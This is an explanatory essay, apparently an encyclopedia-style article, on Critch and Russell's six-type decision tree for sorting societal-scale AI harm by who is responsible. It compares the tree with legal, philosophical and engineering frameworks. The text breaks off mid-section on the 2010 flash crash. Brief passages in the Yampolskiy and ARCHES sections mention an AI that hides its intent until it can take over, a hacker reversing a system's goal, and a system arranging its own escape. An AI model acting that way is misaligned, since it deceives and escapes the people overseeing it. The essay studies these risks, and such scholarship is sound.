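# Sorting large-scale AI harm by who is responsible

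## What does it mean to sort AI harm by who is responsible?

Most schemes for classifying the dangers of artificial intelligence group harms by technical cause, such as a malfunction or a system that pursues the wrong goal, or by the kind of damage. Others group harms by the people behind them, according to whether anyone in particular caused the harm, what those people expected, and what they intended. Critch and Russell (2023), computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, took this approach in *TASRA*. Their decision tree sorts large-scale harm into six types, from harm for which no one is uniquely accountable to harm from states' deliberate use of AI.

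The same event can look different under the two approaches. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount that commentators first pointed to the car's brittle vision system. On that description, the remedy is better vision software and more testing. Investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that preventing such crashes requires changing the pressures on engineers as well as improving the technology. Governments usually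 change those pressures through regulation and legal liability.

After the death, a court sentenced the safety driver, the employee behind the wheel, for endangerment. Uber's self-driving unit settled the family's civil case, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) accept that the driver was negligent but argue that focusing on the nearest human can hide earlier omissions, such as a poor safety culture or too few safeguards in the vehicle.

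Critch and Russell use "societal-scale harm" for harm to a whole society or to one of its systems, such as the financial system or the global supply chain. Harm to individuals and groups also counts when it is widespread enough, though they don't say how many people that takes. A fault that killed people throughout a national fleet of cars would presumably qualify, but a single road death would not.

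A taxonomy is a scheme of classification, and an exhaustive taxonomy has a place for every case. Critch and Russell point out that being exhaustive is worth little by itself. For example, one could classify every disaster by whether it fell on a prime-numbered day of the month, but this would explain nothing. They think a taxonomy is worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or suggests useful interventions.

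*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose a penalty. For example, the actor may be a government department and the forum an oversight committee. The party accountable for a harm must therefore answer for it and can face consequences imposed by others. Liability is narrower, since it concerns compensation or punishment under the law, and a company that settles a lawsuit may pay without explaining anything.

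Critch and Russell build their tree on three questions: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. These questions concern the actor, not the forum that would judge the actor. The tree can therefore clearly attribute a harm to an actor even when no court or regulator has the power to hold that actor to account, most plainly when the actor is a state at war.

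### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he had the mental capacity to control them. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart treated legal and moral responsibility as branches of a single sense, liability.

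Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list for AI. They leave out capacity, because they assume that the humans involved have it, and they list moral responsibility separately. This gives four senses of responsibility, and the Uber crash shows how much they can differ.

To be causally responsible for a harm, a person or thing only has to be a cause of it, not the main cause. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The car's software plausibly meets this test, as do the driver's negligence and the engineers' decision about the brake.

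Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The driver's task was to watch the road and take over if needed; the engineers' duties included making the car tolerably safe. Porter and colleagues think it unfair to impose such a duty when it is vague, when nobody could carry it out (such as taking control of a vehicle safely in under ten seconds), or when it conflicts with the person's other duties. They give the example of an engineer who must both meet a deadline and deliver something safe. Uber's engineers were in a similar position. Regulators now write role responsibilities for AI companies too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each provider to decide who handles risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)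 explains.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In the Uber case it fell on the driver alone.

By Porter and colleagues' definition, a person is morally responsible for harm only if they caused it, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty. The engineers are strong candidates for responsibility, whatever the courts did, because they switched the brake off on purpose and could foresee that a car without it might fail to stop. The car is not a candidate because, on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, an AI system can cause harm and carry out tasks but cannot bear legal or moral duties.

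### The culpability ladder

How much a person foresaw, and whether the person wanted the result, also determines how severely criminal courts treat them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to draw on, contains four grades of fault. Applied to a harmful result, they run from worst to least bad:

- Purpose: it is the person's conscious object to cause the result.
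- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Purpose and knowledge are easy to confuse. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights campaigner who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The campaigner is practically certain that the night guard will die but would prefer that he survive, and so causes the death knowingly but not purposely. Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the danger. Both require a gross departure from the conduct or care expected of an ordinary person. Awareness can decide guilt, because under the Code the prosecution must prove at least recklessness if a statute does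 not specify the grade of fault. In that case, a person who never noticed the danger is not guilty, even if failing to notice it was very careless.

Strict liability sits outside the four levels of fault, because a defendant can be liable with no bad state of mind and no carelessness. The Code allows it, under the name "absolute liability", for minor violations and for offences under other statutes whose drafters plainly wanted it. It matters more in product law. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes a company liable without fault when an AI agent sold under its brand harms a person, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to the firms best placed to prevent the harm. Where it applies, a victim's compensation does not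 depend on what the makers expected, although those expectations distinguish several of Critch and Russell's types.

The state of mind still matters elsewhere. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that US product liability depends on what was foreseeable and what the company knew, and that punitive damages depend on whether it knew of the danger and released the product anyway. They also note the awkward consequence that the AI companies that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence against themselves.

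### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is also the source of a common taxonomy that sorts harms by how they come about. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Misuse is unethical use by people, most clearly when they act from malice. These two categories were already standard in 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third, structure, for cases where a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that harm follows even when the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it. They cite the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and, on one prominent reading, contributed to the war. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the risk.

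These categories only partly settle who is at fault. "Accident" covers both a flaw that no engineer could have found and, at least at first sight, the Uber crash. "Misuse" implies a culprit but does not distinguish a criminal from a government. "Structure" comes closest to matching a category in the Critch-Russell tree, harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible, and Critch and Russell cite the 2019 essay when they introduce that category.

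### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The worry that nobody will answer for what computers do is much older than current AI. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that accountability was already eroding as institutions handed important functions to computers. A standard case was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software faults injured and killed patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, still uses it to explain her argument. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability and, with Cooper and other colleagues, updated them for machine learning in a 2022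 paper.

One barrier to assigning responsibility is called "many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In a large software company, no single person makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and import code from outside, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning makes this worse because developers often build on another firm's pre-trained model, which many people also worked on. If the supplier never specified what the model was fit for, it is hard to divide the blame for a bad use of it.

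Bugs are a barrier to accountability because programmers describe them as inevitable, and people seldom blame anyone for the inevitable. But once better debugging tools exist, an error that used to look unavoidable starts to look negligent. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made errors look unavoidable again. If a system detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised, they can present every wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%.

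People can also blame the computer itself, particularly when it has taken over a job from someone who would have had to answer for mistakes. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add a variant in which the company blames the user. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court rejected such a defence in June 2026. Google had argued that people could check its AI search summaries for themselves, but the court held it liable because the summaries were an expression of its own business.

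The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies still claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility, in their licence terms, for damage those products cause. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the new EU directive will not help them because it does not cover lost money. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, with a Green member among those in favour.

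Nissenbaum's barriers anticipate about half of the Critch-Russell tree. Many hands is nearly the same as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Bugs correspond to Types 2 and 3, in which harm turns out bigger or worse than the creators expected. But the tree uses those expectations to assign the type, while Nissenbaum treated "nobody could have known" as an excuse that needs checking. Ownership without liability helps explain why Type 4, willful indifference, can be profitable, but it is not itself a type of harm. Blaming the computer matches none of the six types and belongs with the later debate about a "responsibility gap", in which no human seems fairly to blame for a machine's choice. Nissenbaum was concerned with faulty systems, so none of her barriers match Types 5 and 6, in which criminals or states do harm on purpose.

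She also differs from Critch and Russell on where to begin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, she advised presuming that someone is accountable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows that it was no one's fault. Investigators could then conclude that "no one in particular" was responsible only at the end of an inquiry, whereas that possibility is the first branch of the Critch-Russell tree.

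## How does the Critch and Russell decision tree work?

The tree starts from the condition that an AI technology has led to harm on a societal scale. Five yes-or-no questions follow, all about the people who made the technology. A "no" determines the type of harm, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
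2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, bigger than expected.
3. Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, worse than expected.
4. Do the creators intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are the creators mainly state actors, meaning that they act for a government body? If not, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

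When Critch announced the paper, he picked out the diagram of these questions as its most important figure. He hoped the paper would make a case for using logically exhaustive arguments to find risks, an approach he thought few people valued outside LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers.

### One chatbot, six types

Suppose a chatbot gives personal advice and learns to produce more of the kinds of replies that bring users back. People come back most after a reply that makes them nervous about a friend or colleague, so the chatbot gradually fills its advice with reasons to be suspicious. After two years, millions of users distrust the people around them. This example adapts a story about an email assistant that Critch and Russell tell under Type 3. The software and the harm stay the same in all six versions below, and only one fact about the makers changes at each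 step.

In the first version, which is Type 1, the chatbot had no single maker. Volunteers wrote the language model, a university group published the learning method, and two hundred small firms each combined the two and sold the result to some fifty thousand people. No firm's product had much effect on society by itself.

Now suppose one small company made the whole chatbot and expected a few thousand subscribers, but it became a craze. The harm would be Type 2. If the company had expected a hundred million users and believed the chatbot's advice would do them good, the harm would be Type 3.

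Next, suppose the company's researchers tested the chatbot before launch and told the managers that it made people distrustful. The managers believed them and launched it anyway to make money. This harm is Type 4, because the managers knew about it but would have been just as happy with trusting users who paid as much.

In Type 5, the managers want the distrust because they plan to defraud the users, and people who have stopped confiding in their friends are easier to cheat. In Type 6, the same managers work for a government that wants to weaken a rival country.

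An engineer who examined the code would find no difference between the six versions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need sales forecasts, internal reports and minutes of meetings. The differences still matter for prevention. A law requiring companies to act on their own safety research could have stopped the Type 4 version. It would not have stopped Type 2, where the company had no such research, and a hostile government would have ignored it.

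### What the tree borrows from safety engineering

Critch and Russell modelled the tree on fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a system could fail. As they describe it, the root of a fault tree is the condition to avoid, and each branch tests some further condition. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so do the end points, or leaves.

Engineers' own fault trees look rather different. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, explain that the analyst starts with an undesired "top event", such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to the events that could produce it. Logic gates join these events together. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. A small tree might have the form

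D = A · (B + C)

where the dot means "and" and the plus sign means "or". The top event D happens if A happens together with either B or C. Engineers can then read off the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the top event. Here they are A with B, and A with C. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, engineers can also use the tree to estimate probabilities.

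Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree of this sort for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Such an AI is possible.
- Someone builds the initial system.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
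- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The catastrophe happens only if all six conditions are met, so each condition suggests a place to intervene. Barrett and Baum therefore add measures such as review boards for risky research and technical confinement of the AI.

The Critch-Russell tree has no gates, and its answers are not causes in this sense. They are more like the answers in a field guide's key, each of which narrows down which plant the reader is looking at. If the chatbot company had foreseen the distrust, the distrust might still have occurred, and the case might only have moved from Type 3 to Type 4.

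Engineers' fault trees don't aim to cover everything either. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree does not model all possible failures, or even all possible causes of one failure, because it contains only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Barrett and Baum likewise set aside AI scenarios that did not involve self-improvement. Critch and Russell say that engineers often use the method to make sure they have covered all possible failures, which seems to overstate what it does. Their own tree is complete, but not because they used this method.

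### Why no case can escape

The reason is easiest to see with letters. Let U mean that the creators are unified, M that they expect a major impact, R that they expect a substantial risk, H that they intend harm, and S that they are state actors. The six types are then:

- Type 1: not U
- Type 2: U, but not M
- Type 3: U and M, but not R
- Type 4: U, M and R, but not H
- Type 5: U, M, R and H, but not S
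- Type 6: U, M, R, H and S

Each statement is either true or false, so every case falls under some type. No case can fall under two, because any two types differ on whether at least one statement is true. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about AI, so any chain of *n* questions built this way gives *n* + 1 types that cover every case without overlapping.

The argument assumes that each question has a definite answer, but Critch and Russell set no threshold for a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk. They do allow for a scattered set of creators who may have no intentions in common. Because Types 2 to 6 all refer to the creators' intentions, Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case those types leave something out. This helps with the two hundred small chatbot firms, but not with a single company whose safety team expects harm while its directors do not.

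Completeness is also very easy to achieve. Even Critch and Russell's prime-number scheme, with one question and two types, is complete. The taxonomy's usefulness therefore depends on whether its five questions are good ones. Critch and Russell defend them by arguing that accountability is closely tied to where new risks may emerge and which policies might work. Their two examples of risks the taxonomy reveals are unexpected interactions among many AI systems and deliberate misuse.

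Sorting five yes-or-no answers into only six types also loses information, because the answers can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Type 1 covers 16 of these combinations, Type 2 covers 8, Type 3 covers 4, Type 4 covers 2, and the last two types cover one each. Some combinations make little sense. For example, someone who expects something to have no major impact can hardly expect it to pose a substantial risk to society. But other combinations that the tree groups together are realistic, and they make the order of the questions important.

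### Does the order of the questions matter?

The question about intent comes fourth, so it applies only to unified creators who expected both a major impact and a substantial risk. Cases classified by an earlier question get a type that doesn't indicate whether anyone acted with malice.

If a criminal writes a small malicious program expecting it to hit a few targets, and it spreads around the world, the harm is Type 2 because the creator is unified but did not expect a major impact. Harm from a well-meaning researcher's prototype that other people put to an unexpected use is also Type 2.

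Something close to this happened in 2016 with Mirai, a program three young men wrote to hijack internet-connected devices and use them to flood websites with traffic. Mirai was ordinary malware, but Critch and Russell offer their tree for harm from "AI or algorithms more broadly". According to PBS's *Massive 2016 botnet attack traced to video game grudges*, the men had apparently built it to knock out competitors' servers for the video game Minecraft. Yet an FBI agent called Mirai the first network of its kind to reach a scale that threatened the internet's existence. Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* puts the number of captured devices at more than 300,000, citing one maker's plea agreement, and says the program was apparently never meant to become a global threat. Mirai belongs in Type 2 if judged by what its makers first expected, although they intended harm from the beginning.

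The makers' expectations then changed. The Daily Dot quotes an FBI investigator who said that they realized how powerful their tool was, after which "it just became a challenge for them to make it as large as possible." By then they expected a major impact and must have had some idea of the risk, so the answers point to Type 5. Critch and Russell don't say when to judge the creators' expectations, and for a program that its makers keep running and improving, that choice can decide the type.

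Suppose thousands of unconnected fraudsters each build an AI system that imitates the voices of people's relatives, and together they steal so much that nobody trusts phone calls any more. This harm is Type 1 because no unified group made the technology, so it falls in the same category as the harm from the two hundred chatbot firms, who meant no harm. Yet Critch and Russell's description of Type 5 mentions "one or more criminal entities", which seems to include the fraudsters. "Diffusion of responsibility" is also an odd name for this case, because although nobody is responsible for the total harm, each fraudster is plainly responsible for a share of it and could be arrested individually.

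It makes sense to ask about unity first, because the later questions are about what "the creators" think, and that is only clear if they act as one. It also makes sense to ask about impact before risk. The question about intent is easier to move. It could come second, followed by the question about state actors if the creators intended harm. The questions about impact and risk would then apply only to creators who intended no harm. The same number of types, six, would still cover every case. Mirai would be criminal weaponization from the start, whatever its makers expected.

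The new order looks like an improvement by Critch and Russell's own test of usefulness, because one of their main remedies for Type 2, professional standards for AI developers, would not have deterred the makers of Mirai. But it would put an attack that outgrew its makers' plans in the same type as a deliberate attempt to cripple a country. It would also leave the fraudsters in Type 1. They would move only if the question about intent came before the one about unity, and if "yes" could mean that each maker separately intended harm.

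A smaller difficulty is that the intent question covers harm to "anyone", not just harm to society. Suppose the chatbot's managers tolerate widespread distrust for the sake of profit, as in Type 4, but also hope the chatbot will ruin one rival. They intend to harm someone, so the case becomes Type 5, even though the harm to society is still a side effect. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, a court would consider the managers' state of mind towards each result separately.

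### Yampolskiy's scheme of 2015

Critch and Russell compare their tree in particular with an earlier taxonomy, Yampolskiy's (2015) *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. It sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous by which of four causes produced the danger and whether it arose before or after deployment, which gives eight categories.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
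| On purpose | An engineer builds a weapon, or an insider sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI, so that it tries to maximize cancer |
| By mistake | The designers give the system a badly chosen goal | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a critical bit in the hardware |
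| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system behaves well for years, waiting for a chance to take over |

Critch and Russell mention the first three causes but leave out "independently", which Yampolskiy used for changes that a system makes to itself. Their tree has no category for such changes. If the chatbot rewrote its own code and became harmful, the type of harm would still depend on what its makers expected.

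Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that the creators of an AI system share a single intention. When several systems interact, and different people built them for different purposes, there may be no "creator's intent" by which to classify the result as deliberate or mistaken. In the example of the two hundred chatbot firms, each firm's product did roughly what the firm wanted, and the harm came from the products' combined effect.

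The criticism is fair, though not quite complete. Yampolskiy noticed that a group of AI systems may become dangerous even if each one is safe, and put this under "independently, after deployment". But he gave it only a sentence, and that box directs attention to the machines rather than to the people who failed to coordinate. Critch and Russell do not mention another weakness in his scheme. He admits most of the problems he lists would fit in several boxes, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur.

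In Yampolskiy's scheme, Types 2 and 3 would both be "by mistake", and Types 5 and 6 would both be "on purpose". Type 4 fits neither heading well, because the managers in the chatbot example knew what would happen but did not want it. Yampolskiy had less need to distinguish between degrees of carelessness because he was most worried about AI that people make malevolent on purpose, which he considered the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

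His scheme has had a long afterlife. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, developed it into a system for labelling 1,725 risks that they had collected from 74 documents. Each risk gets three separate labels:

- **Entity:** a human or an AI caused it.
- **Intent:** it was intentional or unintentional.
- **Timing:** it occurs before or after deployment.

Each label also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Because the labels are independent, their order makes no difference, and a program like Mirai would count as human and intentional however far it spread. But Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. Under that definition, the managers who tolerated distrust and the managers who wanted it would get the same label, whereas the Critch-Russell tree puts them in different categories.

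### The first version of the tree

The tree's closest precursor is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report in which Critch and Krueger asked how developers might come to deploy an AI that wipes out humanity. They called an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humans could not stop the change. A prepotent system is "misaligned" if humans could not survive what it does.

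The third chapter contains what Critch and Krueger call an "exhaustive decision tree" for such disasters. It has five types, numbered 1a to 1e, and the last covers three motives.

| Type in ARCHES | What happens | Nearest type in the 2023 tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, uncoordinated development | No single team is primarily responsible for the AI | Type 1 |
| 1b, unrecognized prepotence | The team does not realize how powerful the AI is or will become | Type 2 |
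| 1c, unrecognized misalignment | The team knows that the AI is powerful but not that it is deadly | Type 3 |
| 1d, involuntary deployment | The team knows the danger, but deployment happens against its wishes | None |
| 1e, voluntary deployment: indifference | The team pursues another goal and does not care that people will die | Type 4 |
| 1e, voluntary deployment: malice | A military or terrorist group wants to threaten its enemies | Types 5 and 6 |
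| 1e, voluntary deployment: confusion | Bad moral arguments persuade the team to go ahead | None |

The first three rows carry over almost unchanged, except that the 2020 types concern human extinction and the 2023 types cover any harm to society. In the example of uncoordinated development, one group runs an AI system that lacks some crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first group's system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built an unstoppable system.

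ARCHES also helps to explain the order of the questions. Critch and Krueger argue that a team which underestimates an AI's power will have based its safety work on false assumptions, so the AI is also likely to be misaligned. That is a good reason to ask about power before danger. They centred their tree on developers because they were writing for developers. A well-meaning developer needs to know about mistakes more than about malice, which may be why the question about malice comes so late. Critch and Russell kept the focus on creators and left that question late when they extended the tree to all societal-scale harm, where criminals matter much more.

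Involuntary deployment, Critch and Krueger's Type 1d, is the most important earlier category missing from the decision tree. It covers developers who lose control of a system they know is dangerous while they are still studying it. A colleague might release it by accident, hackers might steal it, soldiers might seize it, or the system might arrange its own escape. Type 1d also includes systems that become deadly after deployment through events the developers did not intend.

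The 2023 tree can classify lab leaks as different types, depending on what the developers expected. Critch and Russell give a "lab leak" as an example of Type 2, which fits developers who were confident that their system would stay in the laboratory and so expected it to have no major impact. If the developers thought an escape quite possible and took every reasonable precaution, the answers lead to Type 4, "willful indifference", because they expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm. That label is harsh for people who did their best to contain the system, but none of the five questions is about precautions.

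Confusion does not always fall under the same type either. Critch and Krueger describe developers who would not normally threaten anyone but are talked into deploying a deadly system by somebody, or perhaps by an AI. If these developers knew that people would die, their case would be Type 4 if they had come to see the deaths as a side effect, and Type 5 if they had come to see them as the aim.

The 2023 tree also leaves out the second half of the chapter, which lists four social conditions that make disasters more likely: reckless races between developers, the economic displacement of humans by machines, the weakening of human abilities through reliance on AI, and poor public discussion of the risks. Critch and Krueger state that this list, unlike their tree, is not exhaustive. Economic displacement does appear in 2023, as one of the stories under Type 1. Races have no type of their own,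 and it would be hard to give them one, since Critch and Krueger argue that a race makes all five types in their tree more likely.

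## What if no one in particular is responsible?

Type 1 in the Critch-Russell tree, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from AI that no unified group made. Critch and Russell liken it to a tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little from a shared resource until they ruin it. The other five types all start from an identifiable maker. Type 1 is also the easiest to abuse, because an investigator who gives up too early will conclude that no one in particular was responsible, and the companies involved have good reason to encourage that conclusion.

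### The problem of many hands

The "many hands" barrier that Nissenbaum found in software companies takes its name from a problem in government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People often respond by blaming either whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and what they chose.

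Thompson developed the argument in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. It also doesn't avoid the question of individual responsibility, because when a court fines an organization, people inside it still bear the cost. Thompson doesn't object to such fines, but he objects to blaming only the organization.

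Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He spends much of his effort rejecting excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organization, where one official can easily replace another, but if it excused one official, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome. An AI company makes the same excuse when it defends a risky product by saying that its rivals would release one anyway.

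He also doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse when an executive should have expected that kind of mistake. For example, the head of an oil company may not foresee that a particular crew will skip a particular check, but should expect that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip checks.

Thompson admits that this approach has a limit. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, investigators can blame each person fairly and still find that the damage far exceeds the sum of their faults.

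In 2012, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors used climate change to examine the problem in a case with no organization at all. Billions of people contribute emissions, and hardly anyone's emissions make a noticeable difference. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, they wrote that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, defines the problem as a situation where a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can.

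The article in E-International Relations objects that this way of thinking leads to paralysis. The words "in some sense" partly answer that objection. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits van de Poel and a colleague with distinguishing two versions of the problem. In the backward-looking version, something has gone wrong and nobody can tell who is responsible, while in the forward-looking one, people need to act together. Perhaps no individual deserves blame for the damage to the climate so far, but many people could still have a duty to help protect it.

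Type 1 harm is more like climate change than like Thompson's government departments. A department has a chain of command and someone who can reorganize it, but the two hundred chatbot firms in the earlier example have neither. It isn't even obvious that they form a collective that anyone could hold responsible.

### Putting a number on responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure each party's responsibility when many are involved. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first circulated in 2003) begins with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, because switching any one of them would have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, no single vote is decisive, even though the votes together elected the candidate.

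Chockler and Halpern solve this by allowing some changes to the facts first. An act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on the act after suitable changes elsewhere. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that isn't a cause at all has degree 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the winner's supporters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. After a vote of 1,001 to 0, the degree would be 1/501.

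These degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The winner's supporters have a combined total of 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one. Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the degree does not behave like a probability, even though it always lies between 0 and 1. Chockler, in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), cites evidence that it captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility.

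The same formula works for companies. Suppose that a hundred firms can each hand their management over to AI, and that people lose control of the economy if at least sixty of them do so. If *n* firms automate and the threshold is *t*, then *n* − *t* other firms would have to hold back before any one firm's choice became decisive. Each firm's degree of responsibility is therefore

1 / (*n* − *t* + 1)

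If exactly sixty firms automate, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If sixty-one automate, each has degree 1/2, and if all hundred do, each has degree 1/41. Each firm becomes less responsible as more firms automate, although the harm is at least as bad. Under this formula, the excuse that someone else would have done it carries some weight, but the degree never reaches zero.

A party's degree of responsibility also depends on its size. Suppose one voter controls eight of the eleven votes, another controls the other three, and both support the winner. By Halpern's reasoning, the larger voter has degree 1. The smaller one has degree 1/2, because it would become decisive if the larger one split its votes evenly. Similarly, if most of the hundred AI firms rented their software from one supplier, that supplier's decision to provide it might be decisive by itself, and the harm would look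 much less diffuse.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A firm that thought it equally likely that sixty or a hundred firms would automate would have a degree of blame of about 0.51, the average of 1 and 1/41, even if all hundred firms went ahead. Chockler and Halpern add that courts may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know.

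The measure deliberately excludes a person's intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say President Truman was unquestionably partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally would also require considering what else he could have done. A firm that automated to avoid bankruptcy therefore gets the same number as one that hoped to ruin its competitors. The formula also doesn't determine who should pay, because that depends on legal rules for dividing blame among many parties.

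The result also depends on how the analyst describes the event. When two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first, both throws count as causes in a crude model, but only the throw that hit counts in a more detailed one. An AI harm would be far harder to describe correctly, because nobody knows whether the threshold is sixty firms in a hundred, or whether there is a threshold at all.

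### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell give one real example of Type 1, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September. Their inquiry drew on early analysis by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who quote the official account at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010).

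At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. As the contracts got cheaper, other traders bought them and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

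The high-frequency traders then began passing the contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's summary of the findings, reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. A program that set its pace by trading volume would respond to this activity by selling faster, even though real buyers were disappearing.

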